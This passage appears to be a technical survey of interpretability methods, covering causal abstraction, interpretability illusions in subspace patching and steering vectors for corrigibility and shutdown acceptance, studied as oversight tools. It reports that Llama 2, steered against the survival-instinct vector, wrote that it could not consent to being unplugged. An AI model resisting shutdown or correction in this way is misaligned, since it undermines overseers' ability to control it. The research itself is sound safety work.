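DAS looks for the variable after a rotation, but causal abstraction as such does not require one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues noted that other invertible maps would also be well defined. In general, an alignment map φ turns an activation h into new coordinates φ(h). The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and applies the inverse map to get an activation that the network can process. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that

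- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it
- the network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, with at least one to spare in each layer.

The proof relies on how much information a single real number can store. The map gives each activation that occurs in ordinary use a unique number in every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole input and the value of any variable the algorithm might compute from it. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the rest identify the base. No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so the map can pair it with any unused activation. The proof uses one from which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts for that base and source.

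Such a map is in effect a lookup table. In the two-question version of the shutdown task, one algorithm might determine the requester's authority before reading the question, while another might store the requester's name and do everything else in the last step. The two algorithms agree on ordinary prompts but give different answers after some swaps. An unrestricted map could still give both algorithms an IIA of 100% on the same network.

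The proof does not show that training can find these maps, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether it could. Their main language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, for the order of the names. The team trained maps of different complexity on Pythia, a family of small language models with saved copies from throughout training. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect for the 410-million-parameter model at every stage, even before the model's training began. The model started to solve the task only around training step 3,000. An untrained model has no algorithm for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied it.

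More flexible maps also changed conclusions about where a network stores a variable. In the equality task, IIA with linear maps dropped sharply by the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer keeps the two equalities in usable form there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. For the algorithm that stores only the first object, however, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the trained non-linear maps were still too small.

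### Why restricting maps to linear ones is an assumption

A rotation is much less flexible than a lookup table because it must use the same k directions for every pair. Its success therefore depends more on how the network arranges its activations. In the Pythia experiment, IIA with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues thought this intuitively favoured linear maps, but they could not formally justify preferring them.

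The restriction is a problem if a network stores a variable in some other form. Suppose a model treats a requester as authorised when the two entries of an activation have the same sign. Then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) stand for authorised requesters, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for everyone else. Copying the first entry gives the right result for only half of the 16 combinations of base and source, and no other single direction works for all of them. Copying both entries works, but only because it copies the whole state. The non-linear map to (h₁h₂, h₂) isolates the variable, since its first coordinate is 1 for authorised requesters and −1 for the rest. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a researcher who allows only rotations would miss this variable, while one who allows any map could find variables that the network does not compute.

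Researchers disagree about how often language models store variables non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix as evidence against linearity. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, but say they know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The two sides partly use "linear" differently. A circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate, but no single direction gives the position on the circle.

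Linear maps can also find structure that is not there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. With a small hidden layer, DAS could not raise IIA, but IIA increased once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Large language models have thousands of dimensions per activation, so a subspace learned in one of them needs the same check against an untrained network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can join directions that the network does not connect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found learned parts of a state that had larger effects than the whole state.

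### How defenders of causal abstraction answer

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some map in the class turns the network into a form whose variables can be grouped into those of the algorithm, so that interventions on the groups and on the algorithm's variables have matching effects. The question of whether a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete without a specified class. The theorem shows that the class of all invertible maps is useless for explanation, but it does not refute claims about narrower classes.

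They connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that far too many physical systems count as running a given program if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. A common reply was that the mapping must also preserve causal and counterfactual relations. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough by itself, because the theorem's lookup-table maps give the right result for every swap between real inputs.

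Some further restriction is therefore necessary, and Geiger, Harding and Icard do not settle on one. They mention in favour of linear maps that later parts of a system can easily read information in linear form. They also report that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others needlessly restrictive. Geiger et al. think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, and they recommend studying these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction.

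This answer is sound as a definition, but anyone who reports a high IIA must then say which maps they allowed and why. Researchers can also test whether a map generalises. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low, although their maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names. A lookup table would fail in the same way. The invented team could learn its subspace from one group of overseers and test it on requests with new names, job titles and wording. It could also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scored about as well, the high IIA would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

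The objection largely does not apply to the 2021 study because it copied whole activations and learned no map. But if a model stores the requester's authority and the politeness of the request at the same place, whole-state patching always copies both. The team can still separate the two by choosing inputs that differ in only one of them, as in the last four rows of the table, but this works only for properties the team has thought to vary.

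## Subspace patching that works through an unused pathway

Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping the component along it produces the predicted answer. But swapping part of a state mixes activity from two runs, and the mixture can activate a pathway that is normally inactive. The swap then succeeds even though the model does not rely on that direction for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it first in a network with three hidden units.

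### A network with three hidden units

The network multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1), which gives the hidden state h = (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit holds a copy of the input, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected from the output. The second unit has a large output weight but is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The third unit carries the input to the output.

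Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The two hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Copied from the source | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect on the output, but swapping the component along the direction halfway between them works as well as swapping h₃. The component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 1/√2 in the base and 5/√2 in the source. The swap adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The difference comes entirely from h₁, but the swap splits the change equally between h₁ and h₂. Because h₂ has an output weight of 2, the output rises by 4, from 1 to 5, while h₃ stays at 1.

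The same happens for every pair of inputs, so v has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. A probe along v also recovers the input exactly, because v·h = x/√2. Both results would support the claim that the network uses v to pass on its input, but the swap works only by setting h₂ to 2, a value h₂ never has in an ordinary run.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and others had traced how it does this. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between tokens, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed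 to contribute little.

This MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and compresses them into the 768 that it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation are therefore like h₁, since changes along them don't affect the MLP's output. The team used DAS to learn one direction in this hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on pairs of prompts that differed only in which name came first, using names and sentence templates absent from training.

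Let D be the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The team measured

reduction in D = 1 − (D after the swap) / (D before the swap)

A reduction of 100% means that the two names score equally on average, and a larger reduction means that the wrong name tends to score higher.

| What the swap copies | Reduction in D | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
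| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying the MLP's whole activation slightly raised D, although this too should have reduced D if the MLP passed on the order of the names. A second test is to remove the disconnected part of the MLP direction, which cannot affect the output by itself. A direction that the model uses should work about as well without that part. The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction lost little.

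In one further test, the disconnected part of the MLP direction separated the two orders of names much more clearly than the connected part did, just as h₁ varies with the input while h₂ does not. Another test examined the MLP's contribution along the direction that the later heads respond to. This contribution depended only weakly on name order before the swap, but strongly and in the opposite direction afterward.

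In the most informative test, the team trained a direction in the activations of an MLP with random weights, then added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This reduced D more than the original direction had. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the direction's success depends mainly on the MLP's position in the network.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Swapping activations along a learned direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and copying the whole MLP activation had little effect. They also showed that such swaps closely correspond to a common method of editing facts in a model's weights. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

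They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it, and checking the result with other tests. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and looks for subspaces that vary independently of one another, rather than choosing them by the size of their effect. In the toy network, h₁ and h₃ always change together, so this criterion would not separate v from the rest of the state.

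### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the second test to the toy network and find that h₃ itself fails. The output responds only to changes along the direction (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of the h₃ direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8, while swapping h₃ gives 5.

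This result depends on the vector's length. Swapping a component requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make h₃ fail by more. But v then passes too, because its connected part lies on the same line, so the toy network is too simple for this test. In GPT-2, the connected part can point anywhere in a space of up to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions.

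They are right about the more general point that activations naturally vary along disconnected dimensions, and that a direction that follows this variation will usually have a disconnected part. When the toy network's input changes from 1 to 5, its state changes by (4, 0, 4), and the change in h₁ does not affect the output. A large disconnected part is therefore not enough reason to reject a direction.

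Wu and colleagues also question the language-model evidence. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that D can fall by half without changing an answer, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The actual shift was much larger. D averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift matters for a single component, since at least four heads write the name-order signal and three read it.

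The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others. Such a direction may only copy the source's answer, so finding one is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what an effect means when patching the whole component does not produce it. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

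Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two signals about name order that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely, partly because random weights produce the same effect. They argue that almost every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the task. They also concede that the distinction between used and unused pathways depends on what counts as a unit. After a suitable rotation of the toy network's hidden state, v carries the input to the output, and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. In a real model, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components that seem to have different functions.

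For claims about dispositions, what happens in ordinary runs matters more than the choice of word. Suppose the invented team finds that patching along a learned direction in an MLP layer makes its model accept shutdown, but copying the layer's whole activation from an accepting run has no effect. The team has found a way to make the model accept shutdown, but no evidence that this layer is why the model accepts shutdown when nobody intervenes.

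### When part of a state does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison with the whole state into a general reference for learned directions. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per small change in each entry of the state. Swapping along a direction d moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so the output changes by approximately

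e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. The result holds to first order, which means that it ignores curvature in the network's response. The toy network has no curvature, so the sum is exact. With w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), it is

| Part of the state copied | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
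| Along (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| Along (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| Whole state | +4 |

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, the direction with the largest effect is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Swapping along it raises the output by 8.3, from 1 to 9.3, although the source run gives only 5. The other two perpendicular directions together lower the output by 4.3.

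This best direction lies halfway between the direction in which the state changes and the direction to which the output responds. For one pair of inputs, if θ is the angle between them and copying the whole state has a positive effect, then

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

In the toy network, θ is about 72° and the ratio is 2.1. The more the two directions diverge, the more the effect of patching a single direction can exceed the effect of patching the whole state, even though the single direction isolates the variable no better.

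Training will move the learned direction towards this one if the objective keeps improving as the effect grows. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which falls as the source's answer becomes more probable. Copying the whole state seldom makes that answer certain, so the loss can keep falling after the learned direction has matched the whole state's effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first examined the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call this effect the total effect, T. The effect of directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across models. When they trained the same initial directions to match T instead, the effect was typically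 within 3% of T. The choice of objective therefore explains most of the excess.

The team compared learned directions with whole-state patching at 18,221 locations in six small models. The cross-entropy directions had significantly larger effects at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole state shifted the model's verdict by 0.09 T, while the learned direction shifted it by 0.86 T. Most of the extra effect came from increased attention to that word in later layers. When the team held attention patterns at their original values, 89% of the direction's effect disappeared.

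At 4,300 locations, patching the learned direction had an effect, but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. The learned direction's effects at these locations were usually small (median 0.04 T). A map of only the learned effects would still mark these locations as places where the model processes the variable.

Untrained directions behaved differently. Swapping along a difference of means had about the same effect as copying the whole state, except in one task where the method did not apply. This is mildly reassuring for steering vectors, which are often differences of means. But a swap moves the component only as far as its value in the source run, whereas steering can add a vector at any strength. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test steering, and their models were not instruction-tuned.

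### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check to accompany any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same location, both alone and together with one other part of the input, and take the larger value as the reference. Choose between the two on the training pairs, and report an interval for the result on test pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and do not count it as further evidence about the location.
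3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the model uses that location.

In each case, they also recommend repeating the swap with attention patterns frozen, which shows how much of the effect depends on changed attention.

In GPT-2, the check would flag the MLP direction, because copying the whole layer did not reduce D at all. It would also report an excess for the residual-stream direction, 140.7% against 123.6%, even though that direction passed the other tests, so an excess does not mean that a direction is wrong. A wrong direction can also have a ratio of 1, as v does in the toy network, where it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The check measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a location, and other tests must establish whether the direction follows the variable.

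Accuracy can fail to show that patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state. If whole-state patching already gives the predicted answer on every pair, a learned direction with three times the effect gets the same score. The invented team should therefore report how far each swap moves the odds of accepting shutdown, as well as how many answers change.

Whole-state patching can also fail to distinguish between hypotheses about how a model computes its output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines pairs of components A and B, where A feeds into B. Suppose that A's value, a, is 0 in the original run and that B normally computes b = a. Two hypotheses about the output are y = b and y = b + a(b − a). If the experimenter changes only A, then B recomputes and b − a stays 0. If the experimenter changes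 only B, a stays 0. The two hypotheses agree on every such test, but if the experimenter sets a = 1 and b = 3 together, the first gives y = 3 and the second gives y = 5.

To test whether B's effect depends on A, the experimenter has to change A and then compare the outputs with B's original value and with a replacement value. Kadu and colleagues did this for two connected heads in GPT-2's name task. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Single patches were therefore a good guide for this pair, but that may not hold for other components. If a model weighs a requester's authority against what it stands to lose, patching one factor at a time could miss how the two interact.

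### States outside the normal range

No input to the toy network produces the state (3, 2, 1) or the state (1, 0, 5), which results from swapping h₃. The departure in (1, 0, 5) is harmless because it makes h₁ inconsistent with h₃, and no later computation uses h₁. The departure in (3, 2, 1) activates h₂, which affects the output. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in contexts that the experiment did not cover. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious may depend on the claim being made.

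Their main example involves a difference of means, so it bears directly on steering vectors. A small network assigns an activation to class A if at least one of three hidden units becomes active:

- unit 1 is active if 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ exceeds 0.5
- unit 2 is active if h₂ exceeds 0.5
- unit 3 is active if h₁ + h₂ exceeds h₃ + h₄.

Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates the second. Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network assigns to class A. The vector changes the classification through a pathway that class A does not use, because the patched activation activates only the third unit and none of the four original activations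 activates that unit.

Grant and colleagues then move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of the two class A activations, and the network no longer assigns it to class A. They take this to confirm that the effect came from leaving the normal range. However, the nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the class A average, and it activates no unit. The network may therefore not treat even the average of a class as a member of that class, so a steering vector that moves activations exactly from one average to another can still produce an unnatural state.

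Hidden effects may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, C, which becomes more likely as a context value rises. With the altered activation, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With the four original activations, it switches to C only above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low context values would see nothing unusual. Similarly, a steering vector could appear to only increase acceptance of shutdown until someone tries a different kind of prompt.

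Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference patching, reconstruction with sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS all moved language model activations away from their natural distribution. Some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. They reduced the shift in DAS, without losing accuracy, by also training the altered activations to resemble natural ones with the same variable values. In a synthetic task, directions that caused smaller shifts worked better on new classes. The researchers caution that smaller shifts make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

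*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows how steering can go wrong when a model's activations lie along a curve. Adding a straight vector between two points on the curve moved the model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to it.

Researchers can measure such departures directly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares altered activations in Google's Gemma 3 with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. Under steering, patching and added noise, the activations stayed within 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length and had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. Equally large disturbances at the next token position had much less effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence against general disruption, but it does not exclude a dormant pathway at the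 position under study, because a small change along a sensitive but normally inactive direction would barely change the activations' length or cosine similarity.

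## Corrigibility and survival-instinct vectors made from multiple-choice answers

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) makes a steering vector from a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) and tested it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, an early chat model from Meta. Two of the behaviours, corrigibility and what the team calls survival instinct, concern oversight. Researchers were still building on both vectors in 2026. The experiments measured something narrower than changes in the traits the vectors are named after.

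### From answer letters to a vector

The questions for both vectors come from a collection that Ethan Perez and colleagues released in 2022 to test language models for risky tendencies. Each question has two options, one that matches the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. In one corrigibility question, the developers would like to "change you so you speak in more slang and less formal language", and the model chooses between option A, "Yes, I consent to this change", and option B, "No, I don't consent to this change".

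To make and use a vector, the team did the following:

1. Make two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the matching answer and the other with the letter of the opposite answer.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at the answer letter in a chosen layer L.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all n questions: v = (1/n) Σ [a_L(q, y⁺) − a_L(q, y⁻)]. Here q is the question, y⁺ the matching letter and y⁻ the opposite one. For corrigibility n was 290, and for survival instinct it was 903.
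4. Rescale the vectors so that those for different behaviours have the same length.
5. While the model answers new questions, add v times a multiplier at layer L, at every token position after the user's prompt.

The two copies of a question differ only in their last letter, so the difference between their activations partly reflects the letters. In the slang item, the matching answer is A, so the difference includes whatever distinguishes A from B. An item whose matching answer is B contributes the reverse. If each letter is the matching answer half of the time, these contributions should roughly cancel, and the team hopes the remainder represents the behaviour.

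The experimenters supply both answer letters, regardless of which one the model would choose. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 typically justifies whichever answer it has been given. The vector may therefore capture how the model continues after being given an answer that agrees to a change, whether or not it would have chosen that answer.

To choose the layer, the team steered at every layer with multipliers of −1 and +1 and compared the effects on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and adjacent layers worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter model. Choosing a layer and measuring its effect on the same questions can inflate the result slightly, though similar layers worked best for all seven behaviours.

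### Results in Llama 2

The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, steered at layer 13. Each number is the average probability the model gave the matching option.

| Behaviour | System prompt | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | None | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Corrigibility | Always accept correction | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Corrigibility | Never allow changes | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
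| Survival instinct | None | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Survival instinct | Happy to be turned off | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | Stay alive above all else | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

(A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question.)

These figures are probabilities of an answer option, so they don't measure how often the model would do anything or show how many answers changed. A rise from 0.57 to 0.83 could mean that the probability rose by 0.26 on every question, or that the model switched from near-certain refusal to near-certain consent on about a quarter of them.

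The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because the matching answers appear to be the ones that accept shutdown. The system prompt meant to increase the behaviour describes the model as "happy to be turned off or destroyed", and it raises the unsteered score from 0.35 to 0.52. The team's grading instructions also give the highest score to written answers that express comfort with deactivation. The rise from 0.35 to 0.63 therefore means the vector made Llama 2 more willing to be shut down.

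Later papers use opposite signs for the survival-instinct vector. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) defines survival instinct as accepting deactivation, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reuses the "happy to be turned off" prompt. *OPIUM* (2026) follows the same procedure but defines the trait as resisting shutdown. Anyone comparing these results has to check which answers each paper counted as positive, because a mistake would reverse a finding about shutdown.

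The system prompts also provide a small test of whether the vectors still work when the prompt opposes them. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the score by 0.26 without a system prompt, but by only 0.06 when the prompt told the model never to allow changes. The survival-instinct vector raised the score by 0.28 both without a system prompt and against the instruction to stay alive.

### Written answers

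Panickssery and colleagues also removed the answer options from held-out questions and let the model answer in its own words. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it showed. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model and appear next to its multiple-choice results.

| Behaviour | Measure | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Probability of matching option | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
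| Corrigibility | Score of written answers | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Survival instinct | Probability of matching option | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Survival instinct | Score of written answers | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |

The vectors also have a moderate effect on free text, so they do more than change the choice of letter. With the corrigibility vector added, the model assigned 91% probability to the corrigible option, but its written answers averaged below the middle of a scale on which 10 means a strong willingness to be corrected. Fine-tuning the model on the same multiple-choice answers raised the written scores further, to 6.49 for corrigibility and 8.86 for survival instinct.

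The contrast is clearer at a multiplier of 2. The model was told that it would be unplugged and was asked for its consent. It wrote that it would not resist when the team added the survival-instinct vector, and that it could not consent when the team subtracted it. These questions were not used to make the vector, but they describe the same kind of situation as the ones that were. The model also only wrote about being unplugged and had no means of preventing it.

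### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can rise even if many individual answers move in the opposite direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such cases in 40 question sets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured the model's preference for the matching answer as

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

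where a logit is a token's score before softmax. When only two answers compete, m is the logarithm of the odds. They computed m at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and called its slope the steerability. If every corrigibility question had the average probabilities from the 13-billion-parameter model (0.45, 0.57 and 0.83), m would be −0.20, 0.28 and 1.59, and the slope would be about 0.9.

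A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the matching answer less likely. Every question set had a wide range of slopes, and in several sets almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. The corrigibility set was among the more steerable, and its slopes varied a lot but formed a single cluster around a high median. The near-even splits occurred in other sets, so the corrigibility vector does not fail on half of its questions.

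Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 of these sets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual sets. The thesis's explanation is that a CAA vector averages many differences, one per question, and the average represents them poorly when they point in scattered directions. Steering was stronger and more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector. Both properties can be measured before steering the model, so a team could use them to predict which vectors will be unreliable.

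Reliability also depends heavily on the questions. Tan and colleagues found that question sets ranked similarly by steerability in Llama and Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), even though the models differ in size, design and training data. High steerability for corrigibility therefore partly reflects how the corrigibility questions are written, and is weak evidence about either model's character.

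Two papers from 2026 try to repair the method. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, adjust the multiplier to each prompt and report an improvement on 77% of prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) subtracts the part of a CAA vector to which behaviour is most sensitive. It reports that ordinary CAA moves 30–50% of inputs the wrong way, though some sets in Braun's range do much better.

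### Why balancing the letters does not remove the bias

Part of the variation between inputs comes from the answer letters, and in some sets the letter of the matching answer explained much of it. Tan and colleagues made each letter the matching answer equally often, yet the corrigibility vector had a larger effect when the corrigible option was B. For a set about whether the model can identify itself as a language model, the effect was larger when the matching answer was A.

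This differs from the tendency of language models to favour one letter. Suppose a model with no steering is indifferent between accepting and refusing a change, so m = 0. Adding the vector once raises m to 3 when "accept" is option B but only to 1 when it is option A. The model has no preference for either letter, but it is three times as steerable toward B. Averaging over a balanced test set gives a slope of 2, which hides the gap. Correcting the model's scores for a general preference for B would not remove the gap, because the correction shifts m by the same amount at every multiplier and leaves the slopes unchanged.

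Balancing the questions used to make the vector is also not enough. Let c be the part of a difference that reflects accepting the change, and u the direction from letter B to letter A. The letter effects cancel only if they are equally large in both halves of the data. If the difference is c + 2u when "accept" is A and c − 3u when "accept" is B, the average is c − 0.5u, which still pushes toward B. Even if the vector were exactly c, later layers might respond to it more strongly when the accepting option is B. Tan and colleagues showed that the bias exists, but not which of these mechanisms causes it.

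Bias toward a letter is easy to check because researchers know to look for it, and they can report results separately for A and B, as Tan and colleagues did. A willingness to accept correction should not depend on which letter labels the accepting answer, so a gap between the two results is a reason to doubt that the vector isolates that willingness. Similar biases could depend on an option's length or wording, and in many of the datasets Tan and colleagues tested, the known biases left much of the variation unexplained.

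### Vectors that detect a trait and reduce it

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that have the wrong effect on average, whereas the vectors in the cases so far work on average and fail on some inputs. They studied five concepts, including corrigibility, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Like CAA vectors, theirs are differences of means, but they come from the outputs of individual attention heads instead of the residual stream.

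For each combination of model and concept, the team selected heads whose vectors separated the two kinds of answer well, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85. They added each vector at more than 40 strengths and discarded strengths that damaged the output. In all 15 combinations, they found vectors that pointed toward answers showing the trait but made the trait less likely when added. In an extreme case, a wealth-seeking vector in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the probability of a wealth-seeking answer fell steadily as the strength increased.

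Effects on later heads help explain the difference. Adding an ordinary vector shifted later heads that also distinguish the two kinds of answer toward the pattern they have when the trait is present, while adding an inverted vector shifted them toward the pattern for its absence. The sign of the average shift correctly classified 82% of 90 selected vectors as ordinary or inverted before the model generated any text. Torop and colleagues treat this shift as a symptom of the inversion, whose cause they leave open.

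They then used the sign of the shift to correct a common steering method, which selects the heads whose vectors best separate the two kinds of answer and adds all their vectors at once. Reversing the vectors that had a negative shift improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. The largest gain, 138%, was for corrigibility in Gemma. The 90 vectors don't show how common inversion is, because the team picked the strongest examples, but the gains suggest that it is common enough to affect the method's results.

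Adding the CAA corrigibility vector to Llama 2 increases consent, so the vector has the expected sign. This could only be learned by experiment, because the sign can't be inferred from how well the vector separates corrigible answers from the rest. If a hypothetical team found a direction that detects deference with 95% accuracy, adding it could still make the model less deferential.

### Different vectors with similar effects

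Even if a vector reliably increases acceptance of shutdown, other vectors may do the same. In the three-unit network from the previous section, the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Adding (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 2) or (7, 1, 0) raises the output by 2, although the first two are perpendicular. Someone who saw only the output could not tell which vector had been added.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. For small strengths α, adding v changes a model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

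J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

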